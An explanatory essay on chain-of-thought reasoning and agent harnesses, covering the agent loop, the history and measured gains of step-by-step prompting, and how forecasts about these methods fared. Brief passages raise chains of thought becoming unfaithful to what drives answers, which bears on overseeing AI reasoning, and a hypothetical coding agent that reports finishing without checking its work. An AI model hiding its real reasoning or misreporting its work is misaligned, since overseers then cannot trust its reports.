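# Chain-of-thought reasoning and agent harnesses in language models: why they worked better than expected and what explains their scaling

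## What are chain-of-thought reasoning and agent harnesses?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. An agent harness is a program that runs a language model in a loop. It carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or searching the web, and adds the results to the model's next input. Both methods can improve a model's work without making its network larger. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code combine the two.

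### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones break into parts. For example, "highest" can split into "high" and "est" (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the network receives only these numbers.

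From a sequence of tokens the network computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary that might come next. One such run from input to output is a forward pass. The result depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which the largest models have more than a trillion. Training sets them. As Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains, the parameters start out random. The network then guesses the second word of a passage from the first, the third from the first two, and so on through enormous amounts of text. After comparing the guesses with the real words, the training procedure nudges the parameters to make the error smaller. In mathematical terms, the model learns to estimate the probability of a whole passage as a product:

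P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it, and that is what a single forward pass supplies.

A predictor of this kind can also generate text. The software around it runs a forward pass, uses the probabilities to pick one token, appends that token to the input, and runs the next pass on the longer sequence. It can pick the most probable token every time, or it can sample, which strictly means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, the procedure is autoregressive, meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next.

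The network applies the same number of layers to every token, however hard the question is. It also retains no information from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a memoryless function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Any history that matters has to be in the prompt. Software usually stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, which saves time but adds no information beyond what is already in the text, because processing the same tokens again would give the same results.

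The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can use in one call. It covers both input and output, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A long chain of thought therefore shares that space with the question and any accompanying documents.

### One problem, answered twice

The standard example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

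Wei and colleagues put a solved example about tennis balls before this question about apples. When the example gave only its final answer, 11, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the example included its working (5 balls to start with, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

The table sets out what the model could read just before it produced each number.

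| Text the model can read | What the next number requires |
|---|---|
| *Answered at once:* the question and "The answer is" | A subtraction and an addition, with no written result in between |
| *Answered in steps:* the question and "23 − 20 =" | One subtraction |
| The same, then "= 3" and the start of a sentence about the 6 new apples | Finding the 3 and copying it |
| The same, then "3 + 6 =" | One addition |
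| The same, then "9" and "The answer is" | Copying the 9 |

In the second version, each pass was no more powerful but had an easier job, because it could read the results of earlier passes. The number of passes can also grow with the problem. In Quanta Magazine's example, adding two 20-digit numbers column by column takes twice as many steps as adding two 10-digit numbers. A model that writes out its work can take the extra steps, while one that has to answer immediately has the same layers available for both sums. How much this helps depends on the problem's serial depth, the number of computations that must happen one after another.

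The procedure does not check a step after the model writes it. If the model had written "23 − 20 = 4", later passes would have had the 4 as input, and the most likely final answer would have been 10. A sensible-looking chain also does not prove that the network reached its answer that way. Wei and colleagues thought the steps suggest how a model might have arrived at an answer, but left open what computation actually supports it.

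### The agent loop

A model on its own can write the text of a command, but the command does nothing until some other program runs it. In an agent, the harness does this. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines the harness as the layer around the model that provides tools and manages the context, meaning the text the model gets to see. The core of it fits in eight lines:

```
transcript = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
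repeat:
    output = model(transcript)
    append output to transcript
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop and show output to the user
    result = execute(tool call)
    append result to transcript
```

A tool call is structured text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. For instance, it might name the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and give a command to display a file. The single call to the model in the third line can involve thousands of forward passes, because the model produces its output token by token, and that output can include a chain of thought as well as the tool call.

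A working harness can be very small, though commercial ones add permissions, spending limits and many other features. In *mini-swe-agent*, a coding agent from a team at Princeton and Stanford, the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is the shell, and each step adds to the list of messages sent to the model.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". At the start, the transcript contains the request, general instructions and descriptions of the tools, but not the file or any information about which tests fail or why. The model first outputs a tool call with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness executes the command, three failures come back, and the first turn ends when the harness appends this output to the transcript.

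When the harness calls the model again, the failures are part of the input, and the model asks to read the source file and the test file. With both in the transcript, it edits `auth.ts` and runs the tests once more. This time all three pass. The model then writes a short message to the user with no tool call in it, and the loop stops. (Anthropic counts each trip round the loop as a turn. OpenAI counts everything between a user's request and the final reply as one turn, so figures for "number of turns" need some care.)

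Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt consists of the entire previous prompt, unchanged, followed by the latest items. Codex does this so the server can reuse earlier computation, which makes the computation needed to run the model grow linearly with the conversation's length instead of quadratically. The transcript still takes up space in the context window, though, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary. The summary can leave things out, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost.

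### What the methods share, and what only a harness adds

In both methods, the model's output becomes part of its later input. This includes reasoning steps such as "23 − 20 = 3" and requests to run commands such as `npm test`. Agents often reason and call a tool in a single step. In Bolin's example, the model's first response contains reasoning and a tool call, and Codex sends both back to the model with the command's output.

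Chain-of-thought reasoning and harnesses differ in where the rest of the input comes from. The apple question contains every fact needed to answer it, and the written steps only work out what follows from those facts. With the three failing tests, a model that has never seen the file can guess what is wrong with it, but has to run the tests to find out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between prompting, which can bring out what a model is already capable of but cannot supply missing knowledge, and a harness, which lets the model act and then reason about what it observes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such observations "ground truth" and treats them as crucial at every step.

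Outside information can also expose mistakes that the model misses. A wrong subtraction in a chain of thought stays there unless the model detects it. But a wrong edit to `auth.ts` may make a test fail, and the failure then appears in the transcript even if the model missed the error. Errors that no test covers can still go undetected.

### Prompting, training and harness design

For several years, the surest way to improve a language model was to make it bigger. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's models. Before then, language networks had at most a few hundred million parameters. Quanta Magazine credits much of the later progress to scaling up, but Wei and colleagues observed in 2022 that size alone had not been enough for good results on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning. Prompting, training and harness design can get more out of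 a network without enlarging it. They are easy to confuse, so it may help to compare how each would address the same fault, a coding agent that reports it has finished without checking its work.

Prompting changes the model's input text but not its parameters. Here the developer could add an instruction to run the tests before finishing. Wei and colleagues also used prompting, but with worked examples instead of an instruction. They wrote eight examples by hand and used them for most of their arithmetic tests.

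Training changes the network's parameters but can leave its size the same. The developer could have the agent attempt thousands of repairs and adjust the parameters to make the kinds of attempts that pass the tests more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, without needing finished examples to copy. If the training works, the agent checks its code without a reminder.

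Harness design means changing the program around the model. For example, a developer could make the harness run the tests after every edit and add the results to the model's context, even if the model never outputs a command to run them.

The harness is hard to separate from the prompt and the model. A harness assembles a new prompt at every step, which is why van Duijn and colleagues describe it as an automatic prompt engineer. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model itself. If a company releases a retrained model with new instructions inside a new harness, readers can't tell from a higher score alone which change caused the improvement. Guo and colleagues go further and argue that an agent's performance is a property of the model and harness together, not of either alone.

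### The puzzle

There was good reason to expect both methods to go wrong over long stretches. In its basic training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, most of it written by people. When it writes at length, it predicts from its own text, including any mistakes. After one mistake, it is continuing a passage slightly unlike those it learned from, which makes another mistake more likely, so the text should make less and less sense as it goes on. This is still a concern. Van Duijn and colleagues describe chains of reasoning steps as vulnerable to accumulating errors, and Anthropic cites the potential for compounding errors as a reason to test agents extensively.

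In early experiments by Wei and colleagues, smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and scored lower with the steps than without them. The largest models answered more questions correctly when they wrote steps first, and they gained most on the more complicated problems. Agents can now make dozens of tool calls on one task and adjust after each result, working from a transcript that consists largely of their own earlier output and the results. It is surprising that a system built to predict other people's text often does better after reading so much of its own.

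## How was step-by-step prompting discovered, and how much did it help?

Researchers were training models to write out their working before larger models made the idea famous. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a network to solve algebra word problems by first writing a rationale, an explanation in ordinary language that leads to the answer. Wei and colleagues credit them with pioneering the use of ordinary language for the intermediate steps, when other researchers mostly used formal languages. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with written solutions, and used it to fine-tune GPT-3, that is, to continue its training on a narrower set of examples. Both projects needed many good written solutions, which are expensive to produce. Over the next few years, researchers discovered that a big enough model could write out its working without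 that training.

### AI Dungeon, July 2020

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and many people first used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story and the characters' lines. According to Gwern Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue*, a later account of the technique, players and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplications, when asked for answers outright. But they could get it to solve them by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of an April 2026 Atlantic article, places the first players to discover this on the forum 4chan.

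Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) printed a reader's email about AI Dungeon players who were using custom prompts to question GPT-3 on matters outside the game. Zach Robertson's forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes an early attempt to get the model to add up a list of numbers. Robertson had it propose a procedure, then ran separate copies, one to return the first item of the list and another to keep a running total. The second copy could do simple additions but struggled with large ones, and Robertson had to deal with mistakes inside the conversation. One commenter worried that people would mostly share demonstrations in which the human's contribution was hard to see, but saw only a little of that in Robertson's post. Another reader tried to reproduce some of the AI Dungeon examples going around and got nothing nearly as impressive.

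These were anecdotes, and they do not show how often the trick worked.

### Scratchpads

In late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues published controlled measurements of several such tasks in *Show Your Work*. To get around the transformer's fixed number of layers, they gave the model a "scratchpad", a stretch of text for intermediate results. The training text for 29 + 57 recorded that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then gave the answer, 86.

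Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Models with a scratchpad learned to add once they were large enough, while even the largest model without one failed. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, the models with a scratchpad kept improving with size, while those without one failed completely.

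Most of the experiments involved fine-tuning, but a few used only a prompt. With four solved examples in the prompt, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out each term first. In a similar comparison on short computer-generated Python programs, accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%. However, the researchers relaxed their scoring for the second figure because the model kept putting its result under the wrong variable name.

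The scratchpad did not always help. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned on 374 programming tasks written by people, the model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of outputs correctly, while the one that answered directly predicted 10%. The tracing model did better with more training data. Each written step adds a chance for error, so a model that performs the steps badly may do better by answering directly.

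### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in January 2022. Their method required no fine-tuning. It used only their eight handwritten examples, which they had not adjusted to get good results. For comparison, they also gave the models the same examples without the reasoning steps.

Wei and colleagues tested five groups of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, each in several sizes. GSM8K was the hardest of the arithmetic sets for most of them. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved, as reported in the final version of the paper. The GPT-3 sizes are presumed, and these are later versions of GPT-3 than the one AI Dungeon players used.

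| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

These models are long obsolete, but PaLM's 56.9% was a record at the time, and it took only eight examples in the prompt. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task and combined with a verifier, a second model for judging candidate solutions.

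Other figures for this result circulate because Wei and colleagues revised the paper. Their January version did not include PaLM, and its main result on GSM8K was a rise from 6.3% to 14.8% for a 137-billion-parameter model. Some later papers quote 58.1% for PaLM, but the final version gives 56.9%, or 58.6% if a separate program redoes the arithmetic in the model's written equations.

Wei and colleagues also read some of the chains. Of 50 that led LaMDA to a correct answer, 48 were sound and two reached the answer by luck. Of 50 that led to a wrong answer, just under half were nearly right, with one minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

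The choice of examples affected accuracy somewhat. When three of the researchers each wrote their own chains for the same eight problems, LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% without steps. Other tasks were more sensitive to the choice of examples. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, one researcher's examples gave 99.6% and another's gave 71.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third then wrote one that worked perfectly.

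### Equations, dots and late explanations

With written steps in the prompt, the model produces more tokens than it does with an answer-only prompt, and it writes down an equation. The text may also help it recall useful knowledge. Wei and colleagues used three altered prompts to test whether these differences explained the improvement. The table shows results for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model on GSM8K and on MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems.

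| What the examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Full written steps, then the answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| The answer, then the written steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |

Writing only an equation gave about half the benefit of writing full sentences on the easier problems, and none on GSM8K. The model seems to have had trouble turning the story into an equation. In one question, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When asked for an equation, LaMDA took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points, then miscalculated the result as 6. Calculated correctly, its equation gives 9, which happens to be the right answer. When it wrote full sentences, LaMDA worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second period and added them to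 the first 4.

The dots tested whether extra tokens help by themselves, since each one gives the model another forward pass. They made no difference, which is decent evidence that the content of the steps matters. But the number of dots matched the length of the equation, which is shorter than a full explanation, and LaMDA wasn't trained to use dots for anything, so the test doesn't show whether a model could learn to compute with filler tokens.

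I find the last control the most informative of the three, because it keeps the explanation and changes only its position.

Worked solutions in the prompt helped only when the steps came before the answer, so that the model could read them before answering. On GSM8K, putting the steps after the answer gave no improvement. On a task that asked for the last letters of the words in a name, LaMDA scored 5.8% with answers only, 77.5% with steps before the answer and 0% with steps after it. The steps must therefore have done more than bring up relevant knowledge, which should have helped in either position.

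### One sentence instead of eight examples

Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. To get a final number, they then called the model again with its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

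They mainly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with further training on following instructions. The sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. This all-purpose sentence did far better than eight relevant examples solved without working, which gave 33.8% and 15.6%. Eight examples with working did better still, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

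This changes how the earlier result looks. The worked examples might have been teaching the model a method for word problems, but the sentence contains no method. Most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. The extra instruction training of text-davinci-002 can't be the whole reason either, because PaLM, which lacked it, went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K with the same technique. (Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several chains, later brought PaLM to 74.4% with worked examples.)

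### Why small models did not benefit

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit from step-by-step prompting at around 100 billion parameters, but some smaller models in their results also improved. PaLM's GSM8K score tripled at 62 billion parameters, and LaMDA's rose a little at 68 billion. Below 10 billion, writing out the steps usually made GSM8K scores worse.

Branwen offers a simple explanation. Suppose a problem takes n steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

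P(correct answer) = pⁿ

On a five-step problem, a model with a step accuracy of 0.6 gets the correct answer 8% of the time. At 0.9 it does so 59% of the time, and at 0.98, 90%. Raising step accuracy by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes a correct answer more than seven times as likely.

The same formula shows why writing out steps can lower accuracy. If a model gets 4% of problems right by answering at once, writing five steps improves on that only if it gets each step right more than about 53% of the time.

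PaLM's scores fit this picture well. If every GSM8K problem took five equally difficult steps, the scores of 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9% would correspond to step accuracies of about 0.53, 0.79 and 0.89. These figures are rough illustrations, because real problems vary in length and models sometimes recover from errors. Still, step accuracy could have improved much more gradually than the scores did.

"Step accuracy" here includes understanding the problem and leaving out no steps, as well as correct arithmetic. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found 20 failures of understanding, 18 missing steps and 7 others. Asked about a 4-foot wire cut into 6-inch pieces, that model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted feet to inches first and got 8. It also corrected many of the other errors. Some small models never reached a usable answer because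 they repeated themselves or rambled.

The model size at which written steps start to help also depends on training. Nye and colleagues got scratchpads to work for addition in models of at most 1 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on 100,000 examples. Training on one narrow procedure presumably makes each step reliable even in a small model. Wei's models had the harder task of picking up the procedure from a handful of examples in the prompt. The 100 billion parameter threshold therefore applies to prompting the models of 2022 and isn't a general minimum for written steps to be useful.

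Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability, meaning that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected to many such claims, arguing that sharp jumps often come from the way researchers score answers. If a long answer earns a point only when every part is right, steady progress on the parts barely raises the score until nearly all of them are correct. With partial credit, the same models can show smooth improvement.

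The five-step calculation is an example of their point, and it makes me doubt that anything abrupt happened inside the networks.

There is still a threshold even when answers get partial credit. Written steps lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones, so they became worth using at some size in between. That change matters to anyone who needs the right answer, even if the progress leading up to it was smooth.

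### Who found it, and why it took so long

Branwen regards the academic papers as rediscoveries of what the players had found. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay about the risks of speeding up AI, claims that the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this delay drastically slowed progress.

Skeptics doubt that the game had much to do with it. They argue that writing out the steps is an obvious thing to try with a math problem, and that researchers inside AI companies had already discussed it. They think the technique caught on around the time of PaLM because models had only then become good enough to benefit from it.

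The players got a general-purpose model to do arithmetic step by step, using only a prompt, about a year and a half before Wei and colleagues published. That gap is shorter than "a few years", though, and the players did not invent written steps. Wei and colleagues trace their work back through Nye and Cobbe to Ling, whose rationales came three years before GPT-3, so there is no need to suppose that Wei's group got the idea from a game.

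The skeptics' argument about timing is partly right. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did about as well as their 137-billion-parameter model, which scored only 14.8% on GSM8K with written steps. That result would have drawn little attention. On MultiArith, however, written steps raised the same model's score from 7.6% to 45.0%. Someone could therefore have found a large effect before PaLM by testing problems of the right difficulty.

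OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic before release and found it weak, but those tests measured how well the model could answer at once. Users soon found that they could prompt it to work step by step. Andy Matuschak, in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that the GPT-3 paper came 19 months before the one by Wei and colleagues, so a publicly available model had been much more capable than people thought. He suggests that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. Wei and colleagues concluded more narrowly that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

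## Who expected these methods to fail, and how did the forecasts turn out?

Many people recorded at the time how well they expected chain-of-thought reasoning and agents to work. Some researchers argued that language models could not plan. Others thought that models matched patterns and would fail on problems that required combining many steps. Skeptics of agents thought that hand-built programs around a model added little and that training on whole tasks would replace them. These views are independent of one another, and some have held up better than others.

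### People who expected it to work

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sketched something close to today's agents in 2015. A year later he described models that would solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning and splitting tasks into parts. Researchers call this approach factored cognition. The hope is that many small steps of reasoning, each simple enough for a person to check, can together answer a hard question.

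In 2020 Gwern Branwen argued that people should conclude little from a failure by GPT-3, because a different prompt might succeed. The players who got GPT-3 to do arithmetic through fictional dialogue that July provided a good example.

Neither of them gave scores or dates, so nobody can grade them as forecasters. They did pick out promising methods early, though factored cognition has only partly come into use. A coding agent usually keeps its work in one long transcript, while factored cognition gives each piece of a problem to a separate process. Separating the work this way can be very effective when the problem divides cleanly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, split up multiplication problems and voted on each step. With enough votes, they got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of products of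 two six-digit numbers.

### The MATH forecast

MATH is a set of competition problems that require a written answer rather than multiple choice. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created MATH, paid forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best score each June for the next four years. The record was then 6.9%. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and a little over 50% by 2025. He thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. Google released a score of 50.3% for its model Minerva on June 30, 2022.

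The forecasters were somewhat unlucky with that date, and Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a prediction without such limits. Even for 2026, Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

One reader of Steinhardt's review recalled that the only results available to the forecasters came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chains of thought or self-consistency. Minerva used both. Google's results show roughly what each change contributed. PaLM, the general model that Google turned into Minerva, scored 8.8% with written steps. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised this to 33.6%, and voting over many chains raised it to 50.3%.

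The largest gain came from training on mathematical text. Written steps weren't enough by themselves, since PaLM used them and scored below 10%. A version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, reached 25.4% with the same kind of training and voting. That is twice the forecast, so size can't be the whole explanation either.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They expected a score of 57%, and the result was 68%. Models of the time usually answered those questions without writing out steps, so part of the error came from underestimating language models in general. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on a test of recognizing deliberately altered images.

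### Multiplication and long chains

Dziri, Lu and colleagues made the most detailed case that written steps would fail on longer problems in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 could discuss advanced mathematics but got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. To find out whether such errors were incidental or a sign of a deeper problem, Dziri and colleagues broke multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem into small operations and recorded which results each operation needed.

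They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training on fully written-out working had the same outcome, even after they spent $40,000 to continue it far past the point where scores stopped rising. (Nye and colleagues had been luckier with addition, where scratchpads helped somewhat on numbers longer than those in training.)

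When models correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, their written working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. Models were also more likely to succeed when the training data contained the same partial calculations. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were largely matching fragments of computations they had seen before, and that telling a model to work step by step could not fix this.

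They added a mathematical argument. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and after a mistake gets back to a correct value with probability at most c. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c

As the chain grows, this upper limit approaches c / (c + ε). With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, no more than about 9% of very long chains would end correctly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar, well-known argument.

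The algebra is correct, but the pessimistic conclusion depends on c being much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues thought this reasonable because a model that continues from a wrong number will usually reach the right one only by luck. A model that rereads and corrects its work can recover more often. If its chance of recovery is 9% at each step, the limit rises from 9% to 90% with the same error rate. The error rate can also fall from one model to the next.

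Later models multiplied much longer numbers. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's o1 struggled only beyond nine digits. o1 was a reasoning model, trained mainly by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. In June 2026 *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, found three models that got every multiplication right, up to nine digits by nine. In May 2025 the same test had found no model that could do the hardest problem, but it had checked the answers against a wrongly rounded figure, so the improvement since then is uncertain.

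Dziri and colleagues were more accurate about how hard it is for models to combine steps without writing them down. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones. Small models can fail on shorter numbers. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models of two to twelve layers that scored under 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard training. Dziri and colleagues' mistake in *Faith and Fate* was to expect much the same limit when models write out their steps.

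### "LLMs can't plan"

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether language models could plan, or find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The group often used Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans across the test problems could be carried out and reached the goal. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, but at most 4% when the researchers renamed the objects and actions and left the puzzle otherwise unchanged.

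A conventional planning program does equally well whatever names a problem uses, so Kambhampati and colleagues inferred that the models were retrieving plans that resembled the problem. They also argued that a model can't be doing principled reasoning by itself, because it spends the same time on every token. A chain of thought gives the model more time. But they had tested step-by-step prompts, including some that alternated reasoning with actions, and found them largely ineffective for planning.

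Self-criticism did not help the models either. The group asked GPT-4 to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color, then to check its own solutions. Its scores got worse because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones. The group called the rush into agents "particularly concerning" because they thought acting without being able to plan was bound to go badly.

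The same group tested o1 within a week of its release. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that an early version of the model solved 97.8% of their 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model. On a disguised version of the problems, o1 solved 52.8%, where no earlier model had reached 5%. But it solved only 23.6% of problems that needed at least 20 moves, and it produced a full plan for more than half of the problems that had no solution. Running o1 cost $42 per hundred problems, while a conventional planner solved all 600 almost for free, in about a quarter of a second each.

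In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. The table shows how many tasks each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings replacing those names.

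| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, which may have helped it. But in the four kinds of puzzle it never recognized, it lost only seven tasks in total. Its results were uneven. For example, it solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while the conventional planner solved 31. The models also used vastly more computing power than the planner.

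The models worked without tools, so these scores can't be attributed to a harness. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning, which probably explains most of it. But the comparison isn't controlled, because OpenAI changed other things between the two models and hasn't published their sizes.

Kambhampati's group described the models of early 2024 accurately, but their general claim that such models cannot plan by themselves has not held up. In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati and others attributed recent advances in planning to models with long chains of thought. They now objected instead to treating the text in those chains as a readable record of reasoning.

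Their practical advice has held up better. They proposed pairing a language model with an outside checker that tests each candidate plan and reports any errors back to the model. A coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests and reads the failures works in much the same way.

### Christiano and Habryka, 2023

In the summer of 2023 Christiano argued publicly that researchers should share what they learned about the abilities of agents. He argued in part that agents are a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, because they work in steps that people can follow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed, and the two then made predictions.

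Habryka wrote that splitting up tasks improved performance on almost nothing, and that "Auto-GPT does not actually work". Auto-GPT was a popular program that had GPT-4 pursue a goal by setting itself subtasks. Christiano did not really dispute the point about Auto-GPT, and had written that such tools caught on before they worked in practice. But he thought chains of thought, simple ways of dividing a task, and human-style tool use were already important, and that more complex agents would soon matter too.

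He offered to bet that there would be "increasingly wide gaps" between a model's snap answers, its answers with a chain of thought, and its results with tools. He thought models did well with written steps almost entirely because they copied how people reason. He guessed that end-to-end optimization, meaning training on the results of whole tasks, would make at most a marginal difference, and he expected it to matter less than the training on human ratings that companies already did.

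Habryka saw little sign that models worked by imitating human steps. When he used Codex, then OpenAI's programming model, it mostly wrote the solution in one go, far faster than he could type. He expected companies to train agents by reinforcement learning in complicated environments and guessed, without much confidence, that this would make a big difference. He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful, meaning a poorer guide to what determined the answer, and that similar reasoning inside the network would take over. He had no strong opinion on tool use.

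Another commenter brought up Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of the harness one at a time and shown that those parts mattered. Habryka called it a good example but suspected that OpenAI could get the same results with a lot of reinforcement learning and a much simpler harness.

| Claim | Record so far |
|---|---|
| Christiano: the gaps between snap answers, chains of thought and tool use will widen | Right about chains of thought. Tool use is harder to score, because many agent tasks are impossible without it. |
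| Christiano: end-to-end optimization will make at most a marginal difference | Wrong |
| Habryka: Auto-GPT does not work | Right, and Christiano largely agreed |
| Habryka: dividing a task among separate processes rarely helps | Mostly right in 2023, apart from cases such as Voyager. It has since worked on some very long tasks. |
| Habryka: reinforcement learning on whole tasks will make a big difference | Right |
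| Habryka: reasoning inside the network will take over from written reasoning | Not so far on hard problems, though models can do more without writing |

Christiano was right about the gap between immediate answers and chains of thought, largely because of reinforcement learning, a method he expected to matter little. It taught models to write longer and more useful chains, which increased the advantage of writing out the reasoning. Habryka foresaw that this training would be important but expected it to move reasoning out of the visible text.

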